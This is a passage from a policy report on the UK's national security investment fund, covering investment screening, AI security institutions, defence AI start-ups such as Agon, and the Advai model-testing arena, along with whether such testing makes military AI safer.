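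The clearance rate also leaves out deals that nobody attempted. If a founder turns down a Chinese investor because a review looks hopeless, there is no notification to count. Goodwin suggest that the low rate of intervention may partly reflect such caution, though they think it could equally mean that the rules cover too many harmless deals. The annual figures cannot distinguish between these explanations, which would need different remedies.

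Screening can also protect NSSIF's aims, because a foreign owner might move production abroad or stop supplying security users. In 2025 ministers let Quantum Design's British company buy Oxford Nanoscience on condition that it kept making and supplying its products from Britain, as Dan Spacie describes in RUSI's *Under Burnham, Investment Screening Remains Hard to Predict*. Ministers can be tougher and still allow a sale. BCLP's *UK investment screening* (2026) recounts how they forced the owner of FTDI, a Scottish chip company, to sell its stake and later approved a different buyer, Willow, with safeguards.

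Most start-ups will lose only some weeks and some legal fees. The conflict is serious for the few companies that make a product the agencies depend on and need more money than British investors will provide. The intervention rate of 1.1 per cent across all notified deals offers these companies little reassurance, and they are the ones NSSIF most wants to create.

Better signals would help these companies plan. Hüsch and Buckley found that the Act shows the government's priorities only to a limited extent. A founder can learn from the list of 17 areas that AI for tracking ships is sensitive, but not which investors would be acceptable or on what terms. The government rejected a parliamentary committee's proposal for a fast track for accredited "allied" capital, according to Paul Weiss' *UK Government Confirms Changes to NSIA Mandatory Notification Sectors*. A fast track based on nationality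 alone would be a mistake, given how many final orders involve British buyers. One for investors that the government has already vetted seems more promising, because the unit would have less to investigate.

The notification rules do not use NSSIF's own vetting, though it could be a starting point for screening. The rules depend on what the company does and how much of it the buyer would own, so an existing NSSIF stake neither creates nor removes the duty to notify. The government did not discuss the fund in its March 2026 reply on the sensitive areas or in its July summary of the year's cases. Officials can presumably ask NSSIF what it knows about a company, but a founder cannot tell from these documents whether taking NSSIF's money makes a later foreign sale easier or harder.

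In July 2026 Andy Burnham's new government moved the Investment Security Unit from the Cabinet Office to the renamed Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, and began dividing DSIT's work among other departments. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* does not specify which department takes over NSSIF. The business department already owns the British Business Bank. If it also takes over policy for the fund, one secretary of state could be responsible both for a public stake in a company and for deciding whether a foreign buyer may invest in it. That would make it easier to plan a company's funding and protection together, but ministers would need to show that the value of the government's stake did not influence the security decision.

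## Artificial intelligence as a security technology in British policy

According to the UK government, the July 2026 reorganisation also moved AI strategy and the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, from DSIT to the Cabinet Office. British policy on AI and security has at least three aims. The Ministry of Defence wants the armed forces to use AI, AISI aims to protect the country from harm caused by AI, and a new investment fund, Sovereign AI, is meant to increase Britain's ownership of the companies that make it.

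The aims can conflict. If the best tool for an intelligence analyst comes from an American company, buying it helps the analyst but does nothing to support British ownership. Months of extra testing might prevent a serious failure, but they also delay the analyst's access to the tool. NSSIF has some part in all three aims, though its customers are the people who want to use the technology.

### Which body does what

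In 2021 the Ministry of Defence promised a defence AI strategy and a defence AI centre, and it had delivered both by summer 2022. The ambition, according to Defence Digital's *The Defence AI Centre* (2022), was for Britain to have the world's most "effective, efficient, trusted, and influential" defence organisation for its size in AI. Like strategic advantage, this is hard to measure. The Defence Artificial Intelligence Centre's more practical work includes running common AI services and developing projects for the armed forces.

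In June 2026 Keir Starmer, then prime minister, set up the Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce, or Taskforce RAID, which reports directly to the head of the armed forces. Its first projects are systems that process intelligence quickly and help with military planning. It has exemptions from standard financial and procedural controls, according to the UK government's *New taskforce to put AI on the UK's frontline*. Ministers said the taskforce would still follow the Ministry of Defence's AI policies and assurance processes, and promised an advisory group that would include ethics experts.

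The AI Security Institute (AISI) grew out of the 2023 task force on foundation models. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* notes that it was called the AI Safety Institute until 14 February 2025. Ten days later, a minister told Parliament that the new name better described what the team had always done. The team focused on AI that could help people make chemical or biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, or commit crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, according to Parallel Parliament (2025). Other teams were responsible for bias and free speech.

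The institute's work changed slightly along with its name. In a letter published by the UK Parliament, the responsible minister described launching a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office and telling the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any source. AISI has since gained closer ties to the prime minister's office. In September 2026, Jade Leung became both AISI's vice-chair and security adviser to the AI Taskforce, a unit in that office, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The AI Taskforce is unrelated to Taskforce RAID.

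Ownership is the latest of the aims to get its own institution. In April 2026, the government launched the £500 million Sovereign AI Fund to help AI companies start and grow in Britain. The UK government's *Digital and Technologies Sector Plan* update lists the fund alongside the enlargement of NSSIF as ways to build strategic capabilities, but NSSIF differs in that it starts from what security users need.

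### The AI and Data theme

NSSIF names six priority industries under its AI and Data theme: advanced analytics, AI security and assurance, edge AI, trust infrastructure, autonomy and financial technology.

Edge AI runs on the device itself rather than in a distant data centre. This matters for autonomy, a machine's ability to act without constant human direction. If an enemy jams a drone's radio link, the drone can carry on only if its AI model is on board. AI security means protecting AI systems from attack, and AI assurance means testing and documenting a system to show that people can rely on it for a given use.

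The fund links the theme to four government policies. Two are military: the Strategic Defence Review, which urged the armed forces to embrace AI and autonomy, and the Defence Industrial Strategy. The others are the 2025 Spending Review, which promised NSSIF more money, and the AI Opportunities Action Plan. The entrepreneur Matt Clifford led work on the plan, which the government published in January 2025 to get more AI built and used in Britain.

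None of the four is mainly about the dangers of AI. NSSIF therefore justifies even its interest in assurance by saying that it wants to use more AI, as the rest of government often does. Researchers at Imperial College London say ministers believe that having outside firms check AI systems helps with legal compliance, economic growth and the adoption of AI in defence and security.

### Three companies

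NSSIF has announced funding rounds for two small AI companies, Refute and Mutable Tactics. Refute raised £5 million in a seed round for AI software to counter disinformation. Such software typically looks for signs that many accounts are working together, such as posting the same false story within minutes of each other. This software is dual-use because a bank facing a false rumour about its solvency might want the same product as a government facing a foreign influence campaign.

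Mutable Tactics works on coordinated autonomy for military drones. This generally means that drones divide a task among themselves, so one operator can direct a group without flying each aircraft. The company raised a total of $2.1 million in a pre-seed round, which is usually smaller and earlier than a seed round.

The third company, Agon, is much bigger. On 23 November 2026 NSSIF and Sovereign AI made their first joint investment, in Agon's $70 million Series A round. The Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and National Security Strategic Investment Fund* (2026) put the company's value at $450 million. Agon's release, *Agon raises $70 million in Series A round* (2026), gave the same figures and named the venture firm Northzone as the lead investor.

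Agon is building a simulated battlefield on which developers can train and test military AI. A developer could see how a drone defence system performs against a mass attack, or whether a vehicle still works properly after losing its communications. Running these tests with real equipment is slow and expensive. The simulated opponents adapt, and Agon bases them on intelligence from current conflicts, according to UKTN's *Agon raises 22.5m to build AI training model for defence* (2026).

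The government has not disclosed how much either fund invested in Agon (Wraight, 2026, *Sovereign AI Fund and NSSIF make first joint deal*). The whole round was worth roughly £54 million at that week's exchange rate, more than six times what NSSIF spent on direct stakes in 2024–25. Sovereign AI typically invests between £1 million and £10 million. Even £10 million would be less than a fifth of the round and buy about 3 per cent of the company. NSSIF's investment might be one of the "large bets" its critics wanted, or a small share of a round funded mostly by others.

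Agon probably did not need public money. The company had raised $30 million by July 2026 from backers including Northzone, Lakestar and Lux Capital, and the same firms invested again four months later. In July it lacked a customer it could name, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Anduril founders raise $30mn to build Europe’s synthetic battlefield for defence AI*. NSSIF could probably help more with finding one than with funding.

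Agon is also an odd fit for a dual-use fund. It describes itself as a European defence AI company, although a simulator could in principle train delivery drones too. If NSSIF backs more companies like it, "dual-use" will become a poor description of the fund's AI investments.

### Testing models before the armed forces buy them

NSSIF has also worked with Advai, a British AI assurance company. In November 2025 the Defence AI Centre announced the AI Model Arena, a testing platform it developed with Advai and NSSIF, according to the UK government's *Launching the AI Model Arena*. The announcement describes a partnership and no purchase of shares, so the arena is an example of NSSIF helping government buy technology.

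A military customer specifies a task, such as finding vehicles in photographs, and Advai designs tests for it. Suppliers submit trained models through a common software interface, and every model takes the same tests. Fawcett (2025), in *The AI Model Arena*, explains that Advai checks whether a model behaves consistently in normal conditions, in unusual conditions, and when someone is trying to fool it. For the vehicle finder, these tests could use photographs taken in clear daylight, photographs taken in fog, and photographs of vehicles painted with patterns that confuse image recognition.

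Advai had learned to make such patterns in earlier assurance work funded by DASA. According to a UK government case study, it could design them without seeing inside the model under attack, and make them resemble existing patterns. An enemy will rarely have a copy of the model, so the method gives a realistic idea of the threat.

The arena can assess up to 100 models at once, and the strongest go on to further stages of buying and testing. Fawcett claims that it lets a customer evaluate up to 20 times more models than a traditional pilot, in half the time and for less money. Advai sells the service, so the claim needs independent confirmation, but running identical automatic tests is plausibly faster than having experts examine each system by hand. Taskforce RAID has since sponsored a contest in the arena for models that detect military objects, according to the Ministry of Defence's *DDAITF/008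 Computer Vision Capability*.

Common tests are a clear improvement on choosing between sales demonstrations, but they are not enough to show that a system is fit to use. CETaS (2024), a research centre at the Alan Turing Institute, warned in a policy brief on AI that national security bodies buy from outside suppliers that assurance can create a false sense of security. Assurance depends on the skill and diligence of the people who assess the evidence, and can easily become rubber-stamping. Some suppliers were also reluctant to share performance figures or explain their intellectual property.

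The full CETaS (2024) report covers legal compliance, the supply chain, ethics, performance and security, but the arena's tests mostly deal with the last two. A model could top the leaderboard for finding vehicles even if its maker had no right to use the training images, or if nobody had decided what a soldier should do when the model is unsure. The ministry plans more thorough checks before deployment, and these will matter more than the leaderboard.

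### NSSIF beside AISI and the Sovereign AI Fund

| | NSSIF | AISI | Sovereign AI Fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Get useful commercial technology to security and defence users | Give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI | Build leading AI companies and keep them in Britain |
| Money | Up to £330m over four years from April 2026 | Public research funding, with no investment fund | £500m at launch, with £140m more announced in the 2026 Budget |
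| Main tools | Minority stakes, venture funds, work programmes, market analysis | Model testing, research, work on safeguards | Stakes of £1m to £10m, computing time, fast visas, grants, public contracts |

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has a job that differs most from those of the other two. It studies the most capable models regardless of origin, and most are made by American companies in which NSSIF will never own a share. If AISI finds that a model can help someone plan a cyberattack, the finding is useful whether or not any British company gains from it. NSSIF needs a company to invest in and a security customer who wants the product, so it is badly placed to deal with a danger that nobody can sell a remedy for.

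The two could still help each other. AISI's researchers will often see a new kind of risk early, and NSSIF could then look for companies working on defences against it.

Sovereign AI overlaps much more with NSSIF. The fund chose five areas in its May 2026 strategy, *From investment to sovereignty*: medical research, efficient computing, AI for science, new kinds of model, and AI governance and safety. Defence was not among them. By November the chancellor had added physical and industrial AI, which includes robotics and autonomous systems, and the fund had invested in Agon.

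Sovereign AI and NSSIF also overlap in public contracts. In August 2026 the government opened the first contests under Sovereign AI's £100 million procurement scheme, described in the UK government's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services*. One, with the Ministry of Defence, is for connecting advanced AI securely to defence systems. Another, with the National Cyber Security Centre, is for testing the security of AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Winners keep their intellectual property and can get some payment in advance. NSSIF already offers something similar through its work programmes, so an AI security start-up can now approach at least two government investors that can also arrange a development contract.

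According to Parallel Parliament's *Sovereign AI Fund* (2026), Kanishka Narayan confirmed in May 2026 that Sovereign AI also makes its equity investments through British Technology Investments. The company holds both funds' direct stakes but not NSSIF's commitments to venture funds.

The shared company could make NSSIF's performance even harder to judge. From 2026–27 the company's accounts will include Sovereign AI's stakes as well as NSSIF's. If it reports only a combined gain, gains on one successful AI laboratory could hide years of losses on security start-ups. Publishing separate results for each fund would prevent this without revealing the price of any individual stake.

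Investment in new security products also offers limited protection against AI-assisted crime. In November 2026 the National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI tools (CyberScoop, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). The centre found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new in kind, and thought that good security practice would have stopped nearly all of them. A hospital that has not installed last year's software updates, for example, needs staff to install them more than it needs a new product from a start-up.

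### Does buying AI for security make it safer?

When he announced the Agon investment, Narayan said Britain was well placed to make military AI reliable and trustworthy, and that Agon would contribute to defence AI "built in the right way". There is a sensible argument for this view, since armed forces around the world will buy AI whether or not NSSIF exists. Security customers also have strong reasons to find out how a system fails, because enemies will be looking for the same faults. Simulation lets developers find dangerous faults without putting anyone near a real weapon.

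Opponents can answer that the same work speeds up military adoption, and the government largely agrees. It promoted the Model Arena as a way to "speed up the rate of AI adoption". Agon's chief executive, Tristam Constant, said of the company's next step, "We have built the gym. Now, we're going to start training athletes", according to Fox and Lion's *Agon raises $70m Series A for European defence AI lab* (2026). The athletes are AI models for autonomous defence systems.

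Both sides can be right, because better testing can make each AI system safer and still lead to more accidents overall. If the armed forces have 100 AI systems, each with a 10 per cent chance of a serious failure in a year, they should expect 10 failures. If better testing cuts that chance to 5 per cent but also gives commanders the confidence to use 300 systems, the expected number of failures rises to 15. This increase would not prove that the testing was a mistake, because some of the extra systems might have shot down drones that would otherwise have killed people.

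People also mean different things by "safer". In an engineer's sense, a drone is safe if it reliably hits whatever its operator selects. Other people fear that governments will use force more readily once they lose fewer soldiers by doing so, or that commanders will approve a machine's suggestions too quickly to think about them, and reliability tests cannot address those fears.

No published evidence settles the question for NSSIF. Settling it would require figures on how many models failed the arena's tests, how many of those the ministry would otherwise have bought, and how often the approved ones went wrong in service. It would also help to know whether NSSIF's money brought any system into use earlier. For now, the safety argument is fairly convincing for NSSIF's work with Advai, since independent testing can prevent a bad purchase. It is much weaker for Agon and Mutable Tactics because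 the main reason to buy their products is to fight better, though the products might also turn out to be safer than the alternatives.

On 30 November 2026, a week after the Agon announcement, Andy Burnham called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). His main concern was AI that improves itself without human direction, so backing Agon does not contradict the speech. But Constant, in welcoming the government's money, had described an era of "agentic warfare", in which machines make decisions faster than humans alone can. If ministers want human control to apply to weapons too, NSSIF could ask each military AI company it backs which decisions its product leaves to a person and how long that person has to make them.
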